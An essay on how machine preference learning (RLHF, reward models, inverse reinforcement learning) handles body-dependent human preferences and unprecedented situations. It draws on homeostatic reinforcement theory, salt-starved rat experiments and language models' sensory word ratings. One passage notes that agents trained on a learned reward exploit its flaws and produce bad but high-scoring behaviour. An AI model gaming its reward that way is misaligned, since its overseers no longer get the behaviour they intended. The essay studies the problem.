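# Can AI learn human preferences that depend on the body, and extend them to situations without precedent?

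## What is asked, and how machines learn preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to people's choices, ratings or behaviour to predict which options they rank higher. Developers use it to make language models' answers useful and acceptable to readers. A preference here is a disposition to rank one option above another. What a person says she prefers, what she chooses and what she would endorse on reflection can differ. Many preferences depend on having a body. People want food because they get hungry, rest because they tire and relief because they hurt. A language model doesn't feel hunger, tiredness or pain, and it learns about these wants mostly from what people write and choose.

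In an imagined case, an implant saves a woman's life but permanently keeps her body four degrees below its normal temperature, and nobody has lived that way before. Her doctors can offer a treatment that would warm her but would cause nausea one day a week. She is unconscious after the operation, so they ask the AI assistant that has managed her affairs for years whether she would want it.

The assistant faces two difficulties that are easy to confuse. It has to weigh cold and nausea as she would, although it has felt neither, and it has to judge a life on which no patient has ever reported. Either difficulty can occur without the other. Seasickness is bodily, but sailors have described it for centuries, and a learner can draw on their accounts. A new kind of digital property, by contrast, may raise questions that no one has faced before and that have little to do with the body. Whether a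 learner can capture preferences that come from a body is therefore a separate question from whether it can extend them to cases with no precedent. A system that predicts what people will order for lunch provides some evidence on the first question and almost none on the second.

### What "embodied preference" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things. Some preferences are about bodily states, as when the woman would rather be warm than cold. Others are produced by bodily states but can be about anything. Nausea, for example, may make her cancel a friend's visit. Finally, the body holds certain variables near target values, or set points, a process physiologists call homeostasis. Her body works to stay at about 37 degrees whether or not she has thought about it.

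The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, neglects these regulated targets. He starts with the thermostat, which feels nothing but has a goal in the modest sense that it acts to keep a house within a certain temperature range. By that standard, every homeostatic mechanism in the body also has a goal, set by evolution. People cannot report most of these goals, since nobody can say what their liver is doing. A system that learns only from what people say and choose will therefore miss them, and Miller thinks it would need evolutionary biology, medicine and perhaps biomedical sensors to find them. One of his cases is an anorexic girl who says she should not eat today, although her heart and electrolytes are close to failing. He asks whether an AI assistant should act on what she says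 or on what her body needs.

One objection is that a set point is not a value unless the person cares about it. The thermostat's setting of 20 degrees matters only because the householder wants the room that warm. A fever raises the temperature that the body maintains, but a patient who takes a pill to lower it does not wrong her body. Miller himself accepts that a person's wishes should sometimes take priority, as when a dying patient in severe pain has refused further treatment in a living will while her body is still working to survive. But if a wish can override the body's target, the reason to respect the target seems to come from the person's own interest in living and being well. The anorexia case fits this reading. Feeding the girl is justified because she would very probably be glad of it once she had recovered.

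This narrows Miller's point but does not refute it. Regulated targets are still good evidence of what will hurt or kill a person and what she is likely to want next, including much that she could not tell the assistant herself. The four missing degrees give the assistant reason to expect shivering and fatigue, but it cannot work out from them how many days of nausea the woman would accept to be rid of those symptoms.

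### Values as the brain's forecasts

Something has to connect the state of the body with what the person cares about, and Sotala (2016) proposes a candidate in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He first criticises how economists and decision theorists define preference, as a function from the state of the agent and the world to a choice. This definition works well enough for modelling behaviour, but it treats the person as a black box, leaving out the reasons for a choice. Without those reasons, there is little basis for predicting what the person will prefer when circumstances change.

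His example is the ownership of land. American law traditionally gave a landowner everything above his plot, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether every flight over private land was a trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it made air travel possible and took away little that landowners cared about. A learner that had recorded only the preference for unlimited ownership could not have reached that judgment.

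Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A reward is what the agent receives now, such as food or the end of a pain. The value of a situation is the amount of reward the agent can expect from then on, and a value function assigns a value to every situation. No brain could learn a separate value for each possible situation, so Sotala supposes that it groups situations that have tended to lead to similar rewards into concepts. These concepts take on a positive or negative feeling, or affect, which varies with context and the person's internal state. Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying this affect. In this way, a person may come to value something for its own sake and keep valuing it after the original reward has stopped.

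Bodily events are thus among the sources of value, along with emotional reactions and moral intuitions. A learner built on this plan would map what rewards a particular person, then map her concepts and the feeling attached to each, and rank outcomes accordingly. To evaluate an unfamiliar scenario, it would model how much reward she would get from living in it. Sotala argues that any definition of value should extend to new circumstances in this way. He told Creighton (2019), in *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, that AI systems must "roughly figure out our evaluations in totally novel situations", including ones that people have not thought of in advance. Creighton gives the example of a driver who always takes the slow road to save money, but would not do so while having a heart attack. His past routes don't reveal the reason for his habit.

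The proposal describes what a learner would have to model but does not show that one could do it. Sotala concedes that his framework is not specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Counting the reward that a person would receive once she was living in the new situation also creates a problem, because a machine that stimulated her brain into constant joy would score very well. Sotala's answer is to judge the learner's own actions by the person's existing values, and to rule out rewiring her if that would conflict with them. That seems right for the joy machine. It helps less with the implant, because the woman may dread the cold under her present values but accept it under her later ones.

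### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method of preference learning involves far less modelling of human psychology. In the first step, a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons are attractive because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the other one.

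To turn these marks into numbers, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that people's choices reflect the scores with some noise. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, then gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A score of 2 by itself therefore does not show that an answer is good, or how much anyone would suffer without it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging such a model by how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on, by its calibration and by the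 behaviour it leads to, rather than by its raw scores.

The function that produces the scores is called the reward model. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Picking B, which the model considered less likely, pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard as picking A.

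Once trained, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of the labellers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes it as now just one part of the training that follows a language model's initial learning from text. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

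Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of the full loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to respond. They could pick a winner, call a tie or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers fitted a network's reward predictions to these judgments with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the total predicted reward for each clip. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the network's latest predictions and produced new clips to compare. Because people make mistakes even when the difference in reward is large, the researchers assumed that one response in ten was random. This lowers the example's prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions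 at 0.95.

The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, even though it was unclear how anyone could write a reward for one by hand. This is encouraging for bodily preferences, which people also recognise more readily than they define. But a clip shows everything that makes a backflip good, whereas a labeller who compares two descriptions of nausea sees only words. The data also don't record the state of her own stomach, which may well affect her answer.

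The formula assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, A must beat C with probability 0.88. It also assumes that only score differences matter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that people violate both assumptions in practice. Lambert adds that human preferences drift with experience, while the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the same situation and action earn the same reward every time. A fixed score for a sandwich is wrong for someone who is hungry at noon and full at one o'clock, unless the model also takes into account when she last ate.

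A comparison also doesn't show why one answer was preferred. If the better answers to questions about pain tend to be both accurate and gentle, the label alone doesn't show how much each quality mattered. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can then give weight to a polite tone even where it is irrelevant. Such a model may predict ordinary comparisons very well but would still be a poor guide to the case of the woman with the implant.

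### Learning from behaviour, and leaving the training data

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an agent that behaves optimally, and even then many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour. Real people do not behave optimally, which makes the inference harder. A patient who refuses a painkiller may not much mind the pain, or she may mind it a great deal but overestimate the side effects. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot in general show which combination of preferences and decision-making produced it,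 and that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The 2025 paper proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and learning from them how behaviour relates to reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that what the learner infers will transfer to a new environment, even when the reward is not fully determined, if actions have sufficiently different consequences across the environments in which the agent is observed. The proof does not cover changes to the agent itself, such as an implant.

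Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those people use it in. Preference learning itself creates some of this shift, because an agent that trains against a reward model soon produces behaviour that no labeller has compared, some of which may score highly despite being bad. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons as training went on, which stopped their agents from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Lambert likewise reports that comparisons work best when they use outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Both remedies need someone who can judge the new cases. Such a person exists when the training data merely omitted a common illness, but not when a situation is unprecedented, meaning unlike anything in the data and unlike anything people have faced and learned from. Experiments are needed to determine how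 badly learned preferences fail in unprecedented situations.

### Predicting, sharing and acting

It is possible to predict a preference without sharing it. A dentist who has no toothache can tell that a patient will want an anaesthetic, and a reward model that ranks relief above pain makes the same general kind of prediction. The formula does not require the model to want relief. It is an open question whether never having wanted relief makes the model's predictions worse, and accurate predictions would not show that the model feels anything.

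Acting on a preference is a further step. Sotala divides the problem of value learning into two parts, learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. A system can succeed at the first and still act badly. Suppose the assistant estimates, with good reason, a 73% chance that the woman would want the warming treatment. It still has to consider the 27% chance that she would refuse, how bad each mistake would be, and whether the decision is its to make. If the doctors can safely wait until she wakes, they can ask her.

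## How bodily states set what people want, and what choices reveal of it

How much a person wants a sandwich depends on how hungry they are, so a learner that gives the sandwich a fixed score will sometimes be wrong. The learner needs to model how the state of the body changes the score. Most theories of reinforcement learning don't explain this, because they take reward as given and ignore its physiological origins, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) observes. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives reward from the state of the body.

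### Drive and reward

They describe the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable it regulates, such as temperature, glucose or sodium. The set points make up another point in that space, and the distance between the two points is the drive, D. An outcome such as a drink changes the body's state, H, by some amount, K. Its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

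A simple example uses sodium alone, measured on an arbitrary scale with a set point of 10. The drive is the distance from 10, and a mouthful of salty water adds 3 to the sodium level. An animal at level 10 has a drive of 0. The mouthful takes it to 13, where the drive is 3, so the reward is 0 − 3 = −3. An animal at level 4 has a drive of 6. The same mouthful takes it to 7, where the drive is 3, so the reward is 6 − 3 = +3. At level 8.5 the reward is 0, because the mouthful takes the animal from 1.5 below the set point to 1.5 above it.

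The general formula covers many variables at once:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the drive. When n > m > 1, the formula reproduces several well-known patterns in animal behaviour. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deficit. The mouthful is then worth 9 to an animal 3 units short of sodium (9 − 0) and 27 to one 6 units short (36 − 9), so greater need raises its value. The formula also predicts that animals will be cautious. An animal 6 units short gains 27 from a certain 3 units, but only 18 on average from an even chance of 6 units or nothing.

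One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people do not play chess on an empty stomach. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of sodium and 6 units short of glucose. Its drive is √(81 + 1,296), or about 37.1, and the mouthful reduces it only to 36. The reward is about 1.1, down from 9 when the animal lacked only sodium, although its sodium level is the same in both cases.

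Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward and gives less weight to later rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. The discounting is essential because, without it, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. With plain distance as the drive, an animal that went from level 4 to level 10 would collect a total of 6 whether it went straight there or nearly died on the way.

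The theory also covers behaviour that comes before any deficit. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. An observer who looked only at the animals' present state could not have explained the rise.

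In this theory, reward depends on an outcome's expected effect on the body, because an animal cannot wait for digestion to find out whether a drink was worth having. The animal estimates that effect from taste and smell. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin attracts animals because its taste makes them overestimate its benefit. To model very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a reward bonus that does not depend on need, and their simulated agent then eats past its set point. An animal can therefore seek something its body does not need, even in a theory that bases reward on bodily need.

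### Rats that had never lacked salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a new bodily need can reverse a learned aversion before the animal has any experience of satisfying that need. Sodium suited the test because laboratory animals, like modern humans who eat plenty of salt, almost never run short of it, as Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*.

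The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater followed. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall in the same way, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some stayed against the far wall. The rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

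One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that reproduce the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that strong salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to all levers.

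Later that day the researchers delivered the salt solution again. Signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out the tongue, were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Once the rats' sodium had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test. In a separate group of rats, the researchers measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. Sodium deficiency and the lever together raised it about 1,700% above its level in normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Deficiency alone had weaker effects in fewer regions.

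Twelve rats are a small sample, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) had already reported a similar reversal in preferences for places. The rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When neither compartment contained liquid, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the researchers switched which group lacked sodium, the groups' preferences switched too.

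Salt may be an extreme case, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the neurons responded more strongly to salt than to sugar. The paper describes salt as the only food its authors know of that can either punish or reward, depending on the state of the body. Other needs often change the strength of a preference more than its direction. For example, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is more rewarding to someone who is hungry, and warmth to someone who is cold.

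### What the earlier choices would have predicted

Suppose a developer had fitted a reward model to the rats' behaviour before the injection. The rats consistently avoided the salt lever, so the model might give it a score of −3, against 0 for the lever that signalled nothing. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a 5% chance that a rat will prefer the salt lever. The homeostatic formula gives salt a score of +3 at sodium level 4, which makes the chance 95%. These numbers are illustrative, but the rats' behaviour after the injection matched the positive sign.

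More data of the same kind would have reduced the fitted model's uncertainty without correcting its error. Adding each rat's sodium level as an input would not have helped either, because the level hardly varied. The rules "salt always scores −3" and "salt scores the reduction in drive" give the same score at level 10, so a learner can't determine which is right from choices made at that level. At level 4, their scores differ by 6 points.

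The homeostatic rule succeeds because it includes the set point, the current level and the effect of salt on that level, none of which were in the choices. A learner also has to be able to use these facts. Keramati and Gutkin's basic learner stores a value for each action in each bodily state, and it has to experience a state to learn the values for that state. A rat that learned only this way would have kept avoiding the lever. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a learner that predicts the sensory properties of an outcome and then works out the reward from its current bodily state, so it can respond correctly the first time. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the rats must have remembered the saltiness itself, not only that it was unpleasant.

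However, they prefer a formula from Zhang and colleagues, which adds the logarithm of a factor, κ, to the learned value of a cue. κ depends on the current state. In the state where learning took place, κ is 1 and its logarithm adds nothing. If the learned value is −3 and salt appetite raises κ to about 400, the formula adds about 6, and the result is about +3. The salt experiment fits this account as well as it fits drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin object that a factor tied to the present state cannot explain why animals warm up before the ethanol arrives. Whichever formula is right, somebody has to measure how strongly a new need acts, because this cannot be inferred from the earlier choices.

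The woman with the implant presents a similar problem because her set point is unknown. If the implant keeps her at 33 degrees while her body still defends 37, warming her by four degrees reduces her drive by 4. If the implant has also lowered her set point to 33, the same warming increases her drive by 4, and she might find it stifling. Her choices at 37 degrees are compatible with both possibilities. If she shivers at 33 degrees, her body is still defending a higher temperature. A nurse could notice the shivering within a minute, but it would not appear in the assistant's records of her choices.

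### Byrnes's reading for alignment

Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, drew AI alignment researchers' attention to the experiment. He argued that standard machine learning would not have produced what the rats did. Trial and error could not have taught them to approach the lever, since nothing good had ever followed it. They had not seen other rats do it, so they were not imitating. It was not a fixed reflex either, because they had to learn the arbitrary connection between that lever and salt. Yet they had the goal of eating salt when short of it before they had ever needed it.

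Byrnes related this to the inner alignment problem, which is how to ensure that an AI system pursues the goal its programmer intended. Evolution had, in effect, solved such a problem for salt. He proposed that one part of the brain learns a model of the world, while an older part contains fixed circuits, one of which issues a reward when the body lacks salt and the learning part expects to taste it. The older part has no concept of a lever, so it needs a signal that salt is coming. Byrnes suggested that another component learns to produce this signal by finding which patterns of brain activity tend to come before the taste of salt. The equivalent in an AI system would be a module that identifies what the system is thinking about and adjusts its reward accordingly. He did not claim to know whether developers should build one.

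Byrnes acknowledged one exception to his argument, which is that an agent would behave as the rats did if it could apply its true reward function to imagined outcomes. Keramati and Gutkin's more capable learner works roughly this way. Byrnes doubted that brains do, because the real reward calculation involves thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions, and he could not see how an animal would run all of that on an imagined situation.

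He has since marked the post as deprecated, saying it has "lots of mistakes and confusions". Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024), keeps the division between learned and fixed parts but compares the salt result with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seem to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training did favour the lever. It seems that rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

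Delay may explain the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the liquid came immediately afterwards, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and open a flap to drink it. Rats that were trained hungry kept pressing the lever for food when they were full, but did not go into the food compartment. Byrnes proposes that specific bodily expectations, such as that of salt, fade quickly when there are steps before the outcome. The brain's general estimate of how well things are going extends to earlier steps, but it depends on past experience. He retells Dickinson's story of a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson set off thirsty to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he was close enough to the stalls to see it.

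Byrnes considers the question open. Rats may respond differently to salt and to sugar, although he thinks other experiments count against this explanation. The salt-starved rats may also have been slightly short of sodium earlier, when their ordinary feed tasted a little salty, and generalised from that experience. He considers this less likely but worth testing.

A learner that modelled only bodily needs would therefore have wrongly predicted that the inexperienced thirsty rats would prefer to press for sugar water. These rats may not have wanted the drink, or they may have failed to connect the lever with something they would have wanted very much. Their behaviour in the test fits either explanation, and the same ambiguity affects every attempt to infer preferences from behaviour.

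### Wanting badly or choosing badly

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. Together, the reward function and planner produce her policy, which is what she would do in every situation. The general problem for an observer is to infer the reward function from the policy.

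They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy. For the rats, this would include what they do when sodium runs low, which would fill the gap in the salt data. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

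As a small example, take a patient who swallows a painkiller whenever she has a headache. At least four explanations predict exactly this:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Takes the option she values most | Swallows the pill |
| Pain | Takes the option she values least | Swallows the pill |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Swallows the pill |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Takes the option she values most | Swallows the pill |

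An assistant that believed a woman taking painkillers wanted relief would keep her cupboard stocked, while one that believed she wanted pain but kept acting against that wish would throw the pills away. Watching her take more pills would not correct the second assistant, because it would interpret each pill as another mistake.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of competing explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, but this does not rule out the perverse explanations. A programmer can change the explanation from a patient who seeks relief competently to one who seeks pain incompetently by reversing the signs of the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. The fixed routine is even simpler, since it needs little more than a description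 of the behaviour.

A realistic explanation probably needs a much longer program, because it would have to specify each of the person's biases and its strength. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their choices would have to include that difference.

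Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the perverse explanations are simple, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. Even if the conjecture is false, the explanation with both signs reversed is still almost as simple as the realistic one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

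All learning relies on assumptions, and in most kinds of learning a bad one eventually produces bad predictions. But all four explanations of the patient predict the same behaviour for ever. It seems safe to assume that she doesn't want a headache, but the patient who refuses a painkiller is harder to interpret because the rival explanations are more plausible. Suppose that the side effects would really be as bad as 4 points of pain. She may rate her pain at 6 and wrongly expect side effects of 8, or she may rate her pain at 3 and expect the side effects correctly. The drug would leave her 2 points better off in the first case and 1 point worse off in the second. An assistant that has seen only her refusal cannot tell whether to correct her beliefs or leave her alone.

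### The assumptions people share

People still infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Anyone who sees a man wince and clutch his jaw will conclude that he wants the pain to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour is as ambiguous to human observers as it is to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue them. An observer who has had toothache has an obvious reason to assume that the man is not seeking the pain. Similar bodies may well be one source of these shared assumptions, although the theorem does not establish where they come from.

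Armstrong also argues that such assumptions work only in typical situations. His paper with Mindermann cites evidence of disagreement that makes this plausible. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions in a survey can also change how people describe their own values.

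This casts little doubt on the case of the man with toothache, but it matters for the woman with the implant. Two of her friends might have agreed about all her past complaints and still disagree about what it would mean if she refused to be warmed. One might think she reasonably disliked nausea, while the other might think she had failed to imagine years of cold. Even if they agreed about her new life, that would be weaker evidence than agreement about a headache, because their shared assumptions developed among people whose bodies stay at about 37 degrees.

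### What would break the tie

One solution is to assume something about how people plan. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods treat people as noisily rational, meaning that their mistakes are random, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption rules out the headache-seeker, because someone who wanted pain would not take the pill every time. But many human errors are not random. If a man regularly eats more than he means to, assuming noisy rationality would lead us to conclude that he wants to overeat. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with noisy rationality and then adjusting the model of how a person plans to account for their systematic mistakes. This requires either enough confidence in the starting point or some tasks on which the person's wants are already known.

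Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but he has been betting as if he holds it. She calls, which fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see that she based her decision on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour would conclude that she wanted the money. But the observer would first need to know which of her internal states represented the cards, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

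Bodily reactions provide some evidence of this kind. A rat that approaches the salt lever might expect pleasure or might only be seeking relief from distress. Robinson and Berridge therefore filmed the rats' faces, and over 80% of the rats showed signs of enjoyment towards the end of the lever's appearance, before any salt arrived. Sensors could supply comparable signals from people, but these would still need interpretation. Observing one person in several bodily states would also help. A learner that saw her choose food both when hungry and when full could estimate how hunger changes her choices, though it would have to assume which of those choices were mistakes.

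We need such an assumption even to say what the salt experiment revealed. The rats may always have been disposed to want salt when they lacked it, and the injection merely caused the shortage. Or the injection may have overridden their real preference, which was to avoid strong salt. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour before and after an intervention fits both kinds of description. Most people would choose the first for salt and something closer to the second for an injection that made a rat crave cocaine. The obvious reason is that salt helps an animal that is, or appears to be, short of sodium, while cocaine does it no comparable good. That judgment about the animal's interests does not come from its behaviour.

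### Human reward as the target

Another way to choose among the explanations is to decide in advance which part of a person an AI system should serve. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has examined the proposal that the target should be the human reward function, the signals from which a person's brain learns, rather than her choices or stated desires. One advantage is that a person's mistakes in pursuing what she wants would not count as part of what she wants, because reward comes before planning. Another is that a reward function covers bodily states she has never been in. The salt-starved rats, for example, had no record of liking strong salt, but the rule that made it rewarding was already in place. Butlin is nevertheless uncertain whether systems with this target would help people live good lives.

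Saccharin is rewarding even though it provides no energy, and very palatable food can remain rewarding after the body has had enough. Robinson and Berridge argue that the process that made salt attractive could also make addicts want drugs that they know will be unpleasant. An AI system that gave people whatever their brains found rewarding could therefore sustain an addiction.

The proposal also leaves out reflection. A woman who fasts for her religion gets hungry, and food would be as rewarding to her as to anyone equally hungry, but she has considered her hunger and decided not to act on it. Her reasons come partly from her culture, which gives the fast a meaning that bodily set points don't account for. A defender could reply that culture shapes reward too, since people can learn to value their community's approval in the same way they learn to value money, because of what it brings.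 This may explain how the woman came to care about the fast, but it does not show that her commitment should count only in proportion to the reward it produces. When she is hungriest, eating might easily be more rewarding than keeping the fast, and she would still not want her assistant to bring her food.

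## What language models learn about sensation and emotion from text

The fasting woman could explain in a sentence why she left her food, which an observer could not tell just from seeing her leave it. People often write about being hungry, hurt or frightened, and what they did as a result. In its initial training, a language model learns to predict how such text continues. Someone who has not eaten since breakfast writes about food differently from someone who has just had lunch, so a model that represents who is hungry will make better predictions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this argument about emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using the example of a frustrated customer who phrases her replies differently from a satisfied one. They presume that models also learn to represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, but did not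 test this.

Text can also supply facts that choices leave out. For example, a language model can learn from a physiology textbook how a sodium shortage affects the taste for salt. Other facts about the body are rarely written down. Few people describe how they shift their weight when they stand up, because they and their readers do it without thinking. To find out how much language models learn about the body from text, researchers have mostly asked them the same questions that psychologists ask people.

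### Ratings of words

Psychologists publish large tables of word ratings, called norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how good or bad the thing named is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal) and how easy it is to picture. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how strongly they experience what each word names through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. One of the six senses is interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, such as hunger, heartbeat and breathlessness.

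*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on about 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The researchers gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, except for one phrase. When they asked how far the model experienced something through its senses, they kept getting the reply that it had no biological body, so they asked how far human beings experience it instead. The models were therefore predicting people's experience rather than reporting their own.

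The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for valence, 0.64 for arousal, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. As a benchmark, the researchers also compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. The four models gave 28 comparisons on the seven qualities that did not mention a sense or a movement. In 16 of them, the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movements, and all six involved GPT-4.

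On interoception, GPT-4 fell short of human agreement by only 0.11 standard deviations, while GPT-3.5 fell short by 1.84 and both Google models by more than 3. But overall agreement can hide errors on particular words. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that models rated words such as "leukemia" and "rabies" lower on interoception than people did, although people probably associate these diseases with internal pain or fear. The models also gave high ratings to "poem" and "majesty", which people rated low. They seem to have linked interoception too closely with the language of emotion and too loosely with illness.

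Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models organised words as people do. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but people consider pasta more like noodles because pasta and noodles taste and look similar. The two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the other qualities, but much worse on movements. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and movements, with no reliable difference between the two. The decline from senses to movements is therefore clearer in the OpenAI models. Xu and colleagues suggest it occurs because people write less about movement than about sensation, or because concepts of movement depend more on having moved.

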